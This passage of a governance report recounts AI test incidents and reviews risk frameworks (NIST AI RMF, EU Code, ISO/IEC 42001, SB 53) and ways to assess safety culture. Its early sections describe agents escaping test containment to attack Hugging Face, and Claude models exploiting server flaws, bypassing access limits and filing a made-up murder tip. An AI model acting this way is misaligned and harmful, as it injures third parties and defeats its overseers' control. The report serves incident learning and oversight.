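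OpenAI is also writing rules on which model behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must join the response, and who may pause a test. These rules are directly relevant to the decision of 27 June, when on-call staff had no clear standard for stopping. In August it was still developing some other measures, including a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers an alert. It plans regular automated attacks on its own defences, which will be a better check than its replay of a known attack.

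California has since sued OpenAI over the attack, claiming that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). OpenAI's chronology partly supports this claim. After 27 June, some of OpenAI's staff knew that agents were cooperating and moving through the network in ways nobody had intended, so another attempt to get out was easy to predict. It was less obvious that hundreds of agents would break into another company. OpenAI says only that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

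The lawsuit also affects what other developers will disclose. OpenAI published the decision of 27 June, and a prosecutor can now quote it. American law partly solves this problem in aviation by keeping the Safety Board's conclusions about an accident out of lawsuits for damages, while leaving the underlying facts available. AI has no equivalent protection, so a company's lawyers have good reason to want a shorter report next time. But Hugging Face and the public did not agree to bear the risk of OpenAI's tests, and a company should not escape liability just by describing its failure well.

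### Anthropic's disclosures

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three similar cases, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth in September. The same outside partner had built the tests in all four cases. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

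The fourth case dated from January, but Anthropic did not find it until August. The company had used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts for incidents, and the agents had missed a group of transcripts from tests with internet access. Staff noticed the gap while preparing material for METR, so the outside inquiry improved detection before METR had read the transcripts. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed, and the search found no other case as serious as the four.

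Anthropic disclosed some lesser cases in October. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, bypassing restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on what it could fetch. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

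On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a web form for tips about unsolved murders in Philadelphia. It was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages at the time, as Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports. It wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, although the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not forbid filling in forms.

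The police had marked the tip as spam and never investigated it. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", and The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) puts the delay at two months. The complaint is fair, because only Anthropic could have known that the tip came from a model, and a detective who took it seriously could have wasted a lot of work and raised a family's hopes in that time.

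Anthropic said that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". That is accurate, but in Philadelphia it was partly because of the spam filter. People tend to overlook luck of this kind. In experiments published in 2008, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked people, including NASA staff, to judge the manager of a space mission. Participants rated a manager whose mission had escaped disaster by luck much like one whose mission had simply succeeded. A company that grades incidents only by the harm they caused will make the same mistake.

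In response, Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This was stricter than adding forms to the list of forbidden actions, which would have left other gaps open. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes another broad measure, a classifier that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a human.

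Both companies were slow to detect what their models had done. OpenAI's staff had more warning because they had seen parts of the problem, but they let the tests continue. Anthropic seems mostly not to have looked in the right place. Both were fairly candid about their models. OpenAI revealed more about its own decisions, while Anthropic disclosed small incidents that most companies would have kept quiet. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations, partly at their request, and the police supplied some of the details. Both companies eventually removed a whole route to the internet instead of patching one flaw. Neither can yet show that its new monitoring catches previously unseen incidents.

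### The dispute over learning by release

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in October 2026, arguing that the company learns from its failures in the wrong way. He had worked there for three and a half years and had led the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic, he wrote that OpenAI releases a product, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards. He described this approach, which OpenAI calls iterative deployment, as trial and error. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as saying that it "guarantees periodic failures". He added that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. He also cited the company's failure to prevent its AI from going rogue during testing, according to Deccan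 Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026).

OpenAI has defended iterative deployment for years. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Sam Altman argued that no laboratory can foresee everything people will do with a new model, so developers should release systems gradually and learn from their use. He also argued that gradual release gives the public and governments time to adapt, whereas a company that kept its models secret for years might then release a very powerful one into an unprepared world. The public's quick discovery of GPT-4o's flattery supports his first argument.

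The two sides disagree mainly about whether safeguards improve faster than the stakes rise. Suppose each new model fails half as often as the last, but each failure does ten times as much harm. Expected harm then rises fivefold with each model and is 125 times as high after three, even though the company truthfully reports fewer failures each time. To keep expected harm constant, the company would have to cut the failure rate tenfold with each model. A falling number of incidents therefore does not refute Robinson's argument. The numbers in this example are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones.

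The Hugging Face attack complicates the arguments both for and against iterative deployment. OpenAI had not released the model that did most of the damage and never intended to, so the attack was not strictly a failure of iterative deployment. OpenAI also found that the system prompt and surrounding software it uses in ChatGPT could cut a model's tendency to attack infrastructure in this test more than a hundredfold, so released models may be safer than those in the laboratory. But keeping the model unreleased did not protect Hugging Face. Staff saw a problem, fixed part of it and restarted the tests within days, so in that sense the company was learning by trial and error before any release.

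Robinson wants AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, with layers of backup and slow planning, so that no single human mistake can cause a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote, as quoted by Constantin. This is too confident, because nuclear engineers understand a reactor much better than anyone understands a frontier model. Nuclear operators also learn partly by trial and error. After Three Mile Island, American plants set up an institute to share fault reports, so that each could learn from small failures elsewhere. Robinson's case is stronger if he means that a company should contain its experiments well enough to learn from near misses instead of disasters.

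Besides tightening security and monitoring, OpenAI said it was working more with outside testers and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. These measures address his complaint about containment but not the one about pace, since a company that launches quickly has less time to learn from one failure before the next model arrives. Trial and error also depends on small failures coming before large ones. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the incident a major warning shot and thought it might be the last.

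### Anti-patterns in learning from incidents

Accident investigators who stop at "pilot error" may be right, but the chart that confused the pilot stays in use. A finding that "the model was misaligned" can also be true but unhelpful, because it overlooks the people who chose the model's training, gave it an impossible task and decided what it could access.

| Anti-pattern | Signs | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
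| Near misses counted as successes | The write-up praises the safeguard that held, and the severity score records only the harm done | Grade each event by the worst outcome that could plausibly have followed, and investigate the highest grades as if it had |
| Fixing only the last failure | The repair blocks one flaw or adds one item to a list of forbidden actions, and work resumes within days | Before work resumes, have a separate team try to cause the same harm by another route |
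| Blaming an individual or the model | The investigation ends with a name or with "misalignment", and the only remedy is a warning or more training | Require every investigation to examine the deadlines, budgets and access that people higher up had set |
| Lessons kept inside one team | Researchers have seen odd behaviour for weeks when the security team meets it for the first time | Keep one incident log that all these teams can read, and make one person responsible for passing on each lesson by a set date |

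## What NIST's framework and the other rulebooks ask for

Standards bodies and legislators have already written down most of the practices a company needs to handle dissent and incidents better, although often in a single line each. Four rulebooks matter most to an AI developer: the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, and California's SB 53. They differ in how closely they deal with culture, and even more in whether anyone checks compliance.

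### The AI RMF's four functions

NIST released version 1.0 in January 2023, after several public drafts and workshops. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, the project's web page, describes it as a voluntary aid for organisations that design, develop, use or evaluate AI. It groups the work into four functions:

- *Govern* covers policies, roles, training and culture.
- *Map* covers what a system is for, who will use it and whom it could harm. A company should learn enough from this to make a first decision about whether to build the system at all.
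- *Measure* covers tests, and ways of tracking risks over time.
- *Manage* covers what the company does about the results, including whether it goes ahead.

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) describes Govern as a "cross-cutting" function that enables the other three, Map, Measure and Manage. For the coding agent that broke into 7 of 20 test systems, Map would have identified break-ins as a danger, Measure produced the count of 7, and Manage would mean holding the release. Govern covers the limit of 5, the testers' independence from the builders, and the risk officer's power to call a halt. Without these, people could still argue about what to do with a result of 7 out of 20.

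Govern has 19 subcategories, each describing a result and leaving the method to the company. NIST says that the actions "do not constitute a checklist" and lets users choose among the categories. This flexibility lets a hospital, a bank and a frontier developer all use the framework, but two companies can truthfully claim to use the AI RMF while having few practices in common.

### Govern 4, the category on culture

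Govern 4 describes teams that are "committed to a culture that considers and communicates AI risk". NIST suggests ways to achieve this in the Playbook, an online companion to the framework.

| Subcategory | The result NIST wants | What the Playbook suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | Policies and practices that foster critical thinking and a "safety-first mindset" | Involve legal, compliance and risk staff from the start of design; promote effective challenge; reward safety-first thinking; protect whistleblowers; work to prevent harm at every stage |
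| 4.2 | Teams that document the risks and possible effects of their systems and tell others about them | Set a policy for impact assessments; align them with the law; repeat them regularly, at a pace that suits how fast the system changes; use them in wider evaluations of risk |
| 4.3 | Practices for testing, identifying incidents and sharing information | Equip people to test; commit to finding limitations and telling the relevant colleagues; set rules for reporting, handling and publicly disclosing incidents |

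Eleven of the 14 actions that NIST suggests for Govern 4 begin with the word "Establish", usually in reference to a policy. A company could therefore follow most of the advice quickly by writing policies, without changing how most of its staff work. The Playbook also has questions for companies to answer in their records. One is whether processes for reporting near misses are "documented and available". A company could answer yes even if nobody had ever reported a near miss. Another question is more demanding, because it is about whether staff widely follow the company's practices for sharing information, which are meant to help them avoid repeating failed designs.

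For 4.2, NIST recommends that impact assessments consider conflicts of interest and undue influence on the team under assessment. It says the assessments can inform a decision to go ahead or stop. In July 2026, NIST also published draft templates for companies' public documents about AI. Good documentation might have helped at NASA, where senior reviewers received a two-page account of a day of argument. But a template will preserve a disagreement only if it has a space for one, which a company can add itself to record who objected, why, and what answer they got.

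NIST's newest guidance on 4.3 is much more specific than the Playbook. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, issued in October 2026 by NIST, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the US civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA), lists ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. The practices range from technical controls and staff readiness to notifying the government and informing the public. They apply to incidents in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. Under the guidance, a company should verify and strengthen its containment before it lets agents resume work. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests two days after rebuilding the system its agents had taken over in July, and other agents soon found a new way out.

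More guidance is coming. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft method for designing tests to suit a particular organisation. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports on a May 2026 meeting of more than 400 people from government, industry and universities. Remaining work includes clarifying who is responsible for what when an incident involves a model's developer, the company deploying it and its users.

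### Culture in the rest of Govern

NIST's strongest advice on culture is in Govern 2, which covers accountability. NIST suggests that companies manage testing separately from development, so that testers can correct a system's course independently. It describes structures in which testers report through a risk function or directly to executives, which makes the testers harder to bypass. It also suggests that executives declare how much risk they will accept, and give each level of management the power and resources to keep to that limit. Finally, NIST recommends policies to "counteract confirmation bias and market incentives". This is the closest the Playbook comes to addressing production pressure, but it does not explain what such policies would contain.

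Govern 3 covers workforce diversity and who oversees AI systems. It argues that people with different training and experience will anticipate different risks, which is also why high-reliability organisations hire people with varied backgrounds. NIST wants staff to be able to give feedback without fear of reprisal, and warns that "unstated organizational incentives" can cancel out the benefits of team diversity if senior leaders are not committed to it.

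Govern 5 covers feedback from outside the team that built a system. NIST warns that consulting people can turn into "participation washing", in which a company asks for views it does not intend to use. It suggests being open about the purpose of a consultation. It also recommends written rules for approving, conditionally approving and rejecting a system, and for retiring a system early if the organisation cannot reasonably reduce its risks.

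### The unfinished revision

NIST is revising the framework and will update the Playbook afterwards. The Trump administration ordered the revision in the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), which told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) advises that companies relying on the framework may have to supplement it if they still want to guard against these risks.

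NIST still offers version 1.0 for download and gives no date for its replacement. The instruction does not affect Govern 4, but Govern 3 is clearly at risk because its heading begins with workforce diversity. Deleting all of Govern 3 would also remove a subcategory on human oversight of AI systems, which is unrelated to the dispute. A company that uses Govern 3 can avoid the problem by copying the parts it values into its own policy and recording which version of the framework it follows.

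The framework's name may change too. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. NIST updated its topic page *Super intelligence* (2017) the next day. The page has the new term in its title but still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name. Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that existing legal definitions stay the same for now. The agencies' ten practices for "SI agents" therefore apply to the same systems that others call AI agents.

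### The European Code of Practice

The European Commission published the Code of Practice in July 2025 as one way for developers of the most capable general-purpose models to meet their duties on systemic risk under the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that refuses, as Meta did, must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains a measure on promoting a "healthy risk culture". The Code gives seven examples of indicators:

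- leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the company's safety framework to staff;
- people can discuss and challenge decisions about systemic risk;
- staff who assess risk have enough independence, and incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking;
- anonymous surveys find that staff feel comfortable raising concerns, know how to do so and understand the framework;
- staff use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on what they report;
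- the company reminds workers of its whistleblower policy every year;
- nobody retaliates against a worker who takes well-founded information about systemic risks to the authorities.

The Code's indicators are the best short description of a safety culture in any of the four rulebooks, because several concern what people do. A company with an unused reporting channel would satisfy the Playbook's question about near misses but fail the Code's corresponding indicator. However, the indicators are only examples, so a developer can argue that it has a healthy culture without meeting all of them. The survey results measure safety climate, and employees who distrust the company may not believe the survey is anonymous.

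The Code is also stricter about the decision to release. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), developers must give their reasons for going ahead and leave a safety margin for dangers that their tests may have underestimated. The paper found that the companies' own frameworks often lacked such margins.

### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a standard for the management systems of organisations that develop or use AI. It makes top management responsible for setting an AI policy, providing resources, assigning authority and reviewing how well the management system works. The organisation must also carry out internal audits and correct any problems they find. The standard addresses culture in a note that encourages leaders to model a responsible approach. Notes in ISO standards are not requirements,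 so an auditor cannot fail a company for ignoring this one.

An annex contains a control on *reporting of concerns*, which requires the organisation to have a process for people to report worries about its role in an AI system at any stage of the system's life. The accompanying guidance recommends confidentiality or anonymity, qualified investigators with real powers, protection from reprisals, and a timely response. A company may leave out a control if it justifies the omission in writing, so a customer should ask to see that document as well as the certificate.

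Companies pay independent certification bodies to check compliance, normally with a visit each year. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate. A certificate is evidence that a company has a working management system, but not that its models are safe. Ziosi and colleagues add that the standard mainly addresses narrow AI systems, with one intended purpose. For example, an organisation is expected to work out whether it is a provider, a producer or a customer, and a frontier developer may be all three.

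### SB 53, and who checks whom

SB 53 applies the most direct legal pressure, but it holds each company to a document the company writes itself. A developer that trains the largest models and has annual revenue above $500 million must publish a frontier safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the company's internal governance, its use of outside assessors, how it makes release decisions, and how it takes national and international standards into account. If the company materially changes the framework, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

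| Rulebook | Whom it binds | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| AI RMF | Nobody, unless a contract or a law refers to it | Nobody on NIST's behalf |
| EU Code | Companies that sign it, although the AI Act binds the others too | The EU's AI Office, which since August 2026 has been able to demand information and seek fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Companies that choose certification, or whose customers insist on it | A certification body that the company pays |
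| SB 53 | Large frontier developers | California's attorney general, who can seek up to $1 million for each violation |

Voluntary rules can gain legal force indirectly. Under Texas's AI law, a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review has a defence if it otherwise substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile, a supplement to the AI RMF. This gives companies a legal reason to adopt the framework.

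California's fines are small compared with Europe's. A million-dollar fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that SB 53 fully covers, and a much smaller share for a leading developer. The greater threat is probably the publicity of a lawsuit and the evidence that would come out in court.

Bank supervision in the United States works differently from either regime. In 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency gave its examiners a framework for judging how banks use AI in everyday work such as credit decisions and fraud detection. The framework includes sections on testing, internal audit and independent challenge (OCC, 2026). SB 53 provides for no routine inspections, so California will mostly depend on developers and their employees to tell it what happens inside the companies.

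### A 40-person developer applies Govern 4.1

A hypothetical company of 40 people builds an AI agent for planning chemistry experiments. It cannot afford three separate departments for risk work, which NIST accepts may be impractical for small organisations, but it has a full-time risk lead who reports to the chief executive. The company turns the Playbook's five suggestions for 4.1 into five practices and decides beforehand what would show that each one is failing.

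| Practice | Owner | Record | It is failing if |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risk lead attends the first design meeting for every product and can add requirements | Chief executive | Minutes that list each requirement | She first appears in the minutes after training has begun |
| Two engineers from another team spend three days before each release looking for reasons not to ship | Risk lead | Their findings, with signed answers | They miss a serious fault that the risk lead planted, or find it and the release goes ahead unchanged |
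| Nobody's bonus depends on a launch date | Chair of the board | Bonus letters | People who delayed a launch received smaller rises than similar colleagues |
| Staff can take concerns to a director who is not an executive | That director | A log of concerns and the dates of answers | More than two of ten randomly chosen employees cannot say how to reach her |
| Everyone spends an hour a month on recent near misses and agrees on one change | Head of engineering | Each event, with the change and its date | The same kind of event happens again after the company has marked it as fixed |

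With six releases a year, the reviews take 36 working days and the monthly meetings take 60. Together they take about 1% of the roughly 8,800 days that 40 people work in a year. The risk lead's salary is an additional cost.

The tests in the last column matter most, because every record in the column before it could be in perfect order at a company where nobody had changed a decision for years. A file of signed findings, for example, shows only that a review took place, so the test is to plant a fault and see whether the reviewers notice it. Someone other than the owner should run each test. A company this small should interpret the results cautiously. Even reviewers who catch half of all serious faults will miss two planted ones in a row a quarter of the time, so a miss is a reason to check how much time and access they had before blaming them.

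### The rulebooks against the four mechanisms of drift

All four rulebooks contain measures that could help counter the mechanisms that Barkett and colleagues drew from *Challenger*, the 737 MAX and Three Mile Island. But a company could still get around each rulebook, either deliberately or because it was in a hurry.

| Mechanism | Nearest clauses | What would still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | Policies to counteract market incentives (Govern 2); incentives and independence for risk staff (EU Code) | A launch date set before testing starts, with a memo recording that executives considered the risk |
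| False assurance from past success | Regular checks on whether the tests still work (Measure); a safety margin (EU Code) | A series of models, each only slightly riskier than the last |
| Structural secrecy | Clear lines of communication (Govern 2); documenting and sharing risks (Govern 4); reporting of concerns (ISO/IEC 42001) | A warning that reaches the right person in a summary too short to show why it matters |
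| Erosion of independent oversight | Separate management of testing (Govern 2); outside assessors (Measure, SB 53); the AI Office (EU Code) | Assessors who depend on the developer for access, and regulators who depend on it for expertise |

Risk can build up unnoticed when a company compares each model only with the last. If it accepts any model that is no more than 10% riskier than its predecessor, the risk can reach 2.6 times its original level after ten releases, even though every model passed. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. They report that some developers measure the added risk against their own previous model, others against rivals' models and others against human performance, so the total can rise across the industry without anyone detecting it. British nuclear regulation avoids this by setting fixed limits, such as treating a risk of death above 1 in 10,000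 per plant per year as unacceptable regardless of how the plant compares with others.

The way a company measures risk can also introduce production pressure. In a draft announced in *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), NIST recommends expressing technology risks, including those of AI, in financial, mission and reputational terms, so that executives can compare them with other enterprise risks. This should help a risk officer get the board's attention. But these terms mostly measure the company's own losses, so they will understate a catastrophe that mainly harms people outside the company.

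Another gap concerns models that a company uses internally before release, or never releases. SB 53 covers this use and requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks. But Ziosi and colleagues found that outsiders know far less about how companies make decisions on internal use than about how they decide on public releases, and they cite researchers who suspect that internal rules may be largely absent. Their survey of open problems leaves out communication, monitoring and reporting to keep its scope manageable, so it probably understates how much work remains on culture.

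### Completing every process and still failing

The commonest criticism of rulebooks is that an organisation can do everything in them and still have a disaster. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Navigating AI Compliance, Part 1* offers a way to test this. From eleven cases in industries such as nuclear power and finance, the institute distinguishes three classes of compliance failure:

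- *Institutional failure*: executives are not committed to compliance, and do not create the policies or structure it needs.
- *Procedural failure*: the organisation has a policy, but its procedures and training do not match it.
- *Performance failure*: an employee does not follow the procedure, or an automated system does not work as intended.

An auditor can find procedural failures by comparing documents, and some performance failures by checking records. Institutional failure is harder to detect from documents and records, because an executive can sign a policy without being committed to it.

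*Challenger* does not fit any of the three classes of compliance failure well, because NASA's staff followed the approved process while accepting more and more damage. A company could avoid all three and still drift in this way.

The best argument for written duties is that they give dissenters rules to cite. An evaluator who is uneasy about a launch would otherwise have to persuade her manager, but if policy guarantees ten days of testing and she has had four, her manager has to justify the exception. Under SB 53, she may also have legal protection if she reports that the company is breaking its own published framework. OpenAI's on-call staff had no clear standard for stopping a test when they found the agents' message board in June 2026, and a written standard might have changed their advice.

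This reply is right about specific duties. Nobody can stop a launch by citing a "safety-first mindset", because the people who want to launch will say they have one. Written rules can also help those people, since a manager who has completed every form can treat the matter as settled. And a rule gives dissenters little help if managers can easily waive it, as Mulloy did six times with NASA's launch constraint on the boosters. A company that wants its rules to protect dissent should therefore put numbers and names in them, and require anyone who grants an exception to spend some time on it and sign it.

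### Whether adopting a rulebook changes behaviour

The effects of adopting the AI RMF are hard to study because NIST does not certify users and lets them choose which parts to apply. A company that says it has adopted the framework may have reorganised its testing or only circulated the document. A useful study would have to compare particular practices, such as how often reviewers delayed a release, before and after adoption.

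Research on older standards suggests that outside checks matter. Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied Responsible Care, a programme the American chemical industry set up after the Bhopal disaster of 1984. In its early years, members promised to follow a code of environmental practice but faced no independent audits. King and Lenox reported in 2000 that members were reducing their pollution more slowly than comparable non-members.

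Kala Viswanathan, Matthew Johnson and Michael Toffel got a more encouraging result for OHSAS 18001, a workplace safety standard that did require outside certification. Safer workplaces were more likely to seek a certificate, but even after allowing for that, the researchers estimated that certification reduced injuries and illnesses by about 20%. Government inspections can also reduce injuries. In a 2012 study, David Levine, Toffel and Johnson compared Californian workplaces that the state had randomly chosen for a safety inspection with similar ones it had not. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces.

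These results favour ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU's enforcement powers over a voluntary framework whose compliance nobody checks. They apply only partly to AI, because they come from workplace safety, where injuries are common enough to count and inspectors know what a dangerous machine looks like. Certification might reduce everyday failures at an AI company, such as unmonitored tests or late incident reports, without showing much about how likely the company is to cause a catastrophe.

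### Anti-patterns in using a rulebook

*Compliance on paper* means producing the documents a rulebook calls for without changing how anyone works. It usually starts without any intent to deceive. For example, a customer asks to see a policy within days, a lawyer writes a good one, and the engineers whose work it covers are too busy to read it. Later reviewers see the document and assume that the engineers follow it.

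Checklists cause trouble when people complete them after the decision, because by then the only convenient answers are those that support it. Marketing is a less harmful reason to adopt a framework, since a company that wants a certificate for its website may improve some practices to get it. It does harm when customers and staff believe the certificate covers more than it does.

| Anti-pattern | Signs | Remedy |
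|---|---|---|
| Compliance on paper | Staff cannot describe the policy that governs their own work, and the company has never recorded a breach of it | For each clause, name a decision that it changed in the past year, and rewrite or drop clauses that have changed nothing |
| Checklists filled in after the decision | The form is dated after the launch announcement, all its answers are favourable, and one person completed it in an afternoon | Close the form to changes before the decision meeting, and have the auditors compare its date with the date of the decision |
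| A framework adopted for marketing | The sales team knows about the certificate but the researchers do not, and its scope leaves out the training of models | Publish the scope next to the logo, along with a list of the parts that the company does not yet meet |

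## Judging whether a safety culture is real

Someone deciding whether to trust an AI developer wants to know if its staff would notice a serious danger, speak up about it and get a response. Measuring the company's safety culture helps only if organisations with better scores later have fewer accidents.

### Whether culture predicts accidents

Safety climate weakly predicts injuries to workers. In 2009, Michael Christian and colleagues pooled 90 studies of workplace safety. Across work groups, the correlation between a group's shared safety climate and its accidents and injuries was about −0.39, where −1 would mean that climate predicted injuries perfectly and 0 that it did not predict them at all. For individual workers' views of the climate, the correlation was about −0.14.

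Part of the correlation between safety climate scores and injuries arises because accidents lower staff's opinion of how their employer treats safety. Jeremy Beus and colleagues measured the correlation in each direction in a 2010 meta-analysis. An organisation's climate scores predicted later injuries with a correlation of about −0.24, but injuries predicted later climate scores slightly better, at about −0.29. The survey measure that best predicted injuries was whether workers thought their managers were committed to safety.

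If half of all workplaces had a bad injury record, a correlation of −0.24 would mean that roughly 62% of workplaces with a below-average safety climate had a bad record, compared with 38% of those with an above-average one. An insurer covering a thousand factories could use that difference, but it is much less help to someone judging one company.

Official injury records can make firms with a poor safety climate look safer than firms with a good one. In 2008, Tahira Probst and colleagues compared the injuries that 38 American building contractors had officially recorded with those in medical claims. Firms with a poor safety climate had left out 81% of the injuries they should have recorded, and firms with a good one had left out 47%. At those rates, if each kind of firm had 100 injuries, the firm with the poor climate would report 19 and the other would report 53.

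Nuclear power is a closer parallel to frontier AI, but the evidence there is thinner. Stephanie Morrow, Kenneth Koves and Valerie Barnes (2014) compared a survey of 2,876 staff at 63 American nuclear sites, nearly all of them, with measures of how safely the plants ran. Sites with better survey scores tended to do better on several measures in the same year, including unplanned reactor shutdowns, but fewer of these correlations held for the following year. With 63 sites, a correlation must reach about 0.25 to be statistically significant, which would explain only 6% of the differences between sites. No site had a serious accident in the period, so the study could not test whether culture predicts one.

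A good record on small accidents can mislead, because the habits that prevent falls from ladders do not necessarily prevent explosions. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, found that BP had taken its falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that the refinery's hazardous processes were under control.

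Culture surveys can miss a coming disaster. Stian Antonsen, a Norwegian safety researcher, compared a survey done on the Snorre A oil platform before a gas blowout in November 2004 with the investigations that followed. Staff responses had indicated a good safety culture, but the investigators described a bad one. Even though hindsight probably made the investigators harsher, the survey results gave no warning of the blowout. A good score therefore deserves less weight than a bad one, since frightened or complacent staff can also produce good scores.

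### Blaming attitudes instead of resources

The sociologist Susan Silbey made a more basic criticism in a 2009 review. She argued that people who invoke "safety culture" tend to attribute accidents to the attitudes of those near the bottom of an organisation, and overlook conflicts of interest and differences in power. For example, if an evaluator had two days for a test that needed two weeks, a consultant may conclude that her team lacks a questioning attitude and recommend a workshop for them, without examining the decision to allow only two days.

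This is a fair description of many culture programmes. The concept can still be useful, because an assessor can count time, money and authority as part of the culture, as the definition used here does by including incentives. But an assessment based only on asking staff how they feel will have the bias Silbey describes.

### Assessing a culture from inside

An assessor with access to a company can check what staff say against what the company did. Five kinds of evidence are practical to collect.

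| Evidence | How to collect it | A bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous survey | An outside firm runs it and reports results by team and seniority | Safety staff answer much more negatively than everyone else, or don't answer |
| Interviews | The assessor picks names at random, adds contractors and recent leavers, and asks each for the last time someone delayed a launch | Managers tell stories of successful objections that their staff have never heard |
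| Decisions changed by an objection | The assessor lists every written objection to the last ten releases, and what happened to the date, the safeguards or the scope | Dozens of objections and no changes |
| Time to answer a concern | Dated records give the typical wait and the longest ones | The quick answers all concern small matters |
| Money and computing received | Usage logs show what safety teams got, next to what leaders promised | The team received its share only after a launch |

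No number in the third row is right for every company. If objections never change anything, either the objections are poor or nobody listens, and the assessor must read some to find out which. If every objection succeeds, staff may be raising only those they know will succeed. The evidence in the last row is the hardest to fake, and checking it would have shown that OpenAI gave its Superalignment team less than the fifth of its computing power it had promised.

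Surveys need the most careful interpretation. Suppose a developer asks all 1,000 of its employees whether they feel comfortable raising concerns, and everyone answers. Of the 950 who work outside safety, 84% (798 people) say yes, but only 40% of the 50 safety staff (20 people) do. The company reports that 818 of 1,000 employees, or 82%, feel comfortable, which hides the much lower figure among safety staff.

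The people most likely to discover a danger mostly do not feel able to report it, yet their answers hardly affect the average in a staff survey. If they made up 50 of a company's 250 employees and none of them felt comfortable raising concerns, the company could still report that 80% of its staff did. Their answers are also better informed, because many of them have tried raising a concern, whereas a salesperson may be guessing what would happen.

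The score can then improve because people leave. If 15 of the 30 uncomfortable safety staff resign, the proportion of the team who are comfortable rises from 40% to 57%, although nobody has changed their mind. An assessor should therefore ask people who leave the same question and report their answers alongside those of current staff.

The response rate matters as much. If only 20 of the 50 people on the team reply and 12 of them say yes, the score is 60%, but the true figure could be anything from 24% to 84%, depending on how the other 30 would have answered. In a team that small, people may also doubt that the survey is anonymous, so an outside firm should hold the raw answers and publish only totals.

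### The 2024 expert review of Boeing

The best public model for such an assessment is a review of Boeing that the US Congress ordered after the two 737 MAX crashes. The panel included specialists from the FAA, NASA, airlines, trade unions and other manufacturers. It read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing's documents, studied seven surveys, held more than 250 interviews and met employees at six of the company's sites. In February 2024 it published 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

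The panel's central finding was a disconnect between senior managers and the rest of the company. Executives described a strong commitment to safety, and Boeing's written procedures followed the international guidance, but many employees could not explain what the company's safety culture programme was for. Staff could report concerns in several ways, but some of them, including managers, told the panel they doubted whether these channels protected the people who used them.

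The panel also examined who had power over the engineers who check Boeing's designs on the FAA's behalf. Boeing had reorganised their management to make it harder for others in the company to interfere with them, but the panel found that retaliation was still possible, for instance through decisions about pay or about whom to furlough first. A survey of attitudes would probably not have revealed this.

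In January 2024, a month before the panel reported, a section of fuselage blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight. The panel had not set out to investigate particular accidents, and its report does not prove that culture caused this one. But the panel had reached most of its conclusions from evidence gathered before the blowout, so its review is less vulnerable to hindsight bias than an accident inquiry.

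An AI developer could commission the same kind of review for much less than the cost of a training run, but it would have trouble giving the reviewers the panel's standing. Congress chose the panel's questions, and Boeing could hardly refuse the review because it needed the FAA's approval to sell aircraft.

### What outsiders can see of AI developers

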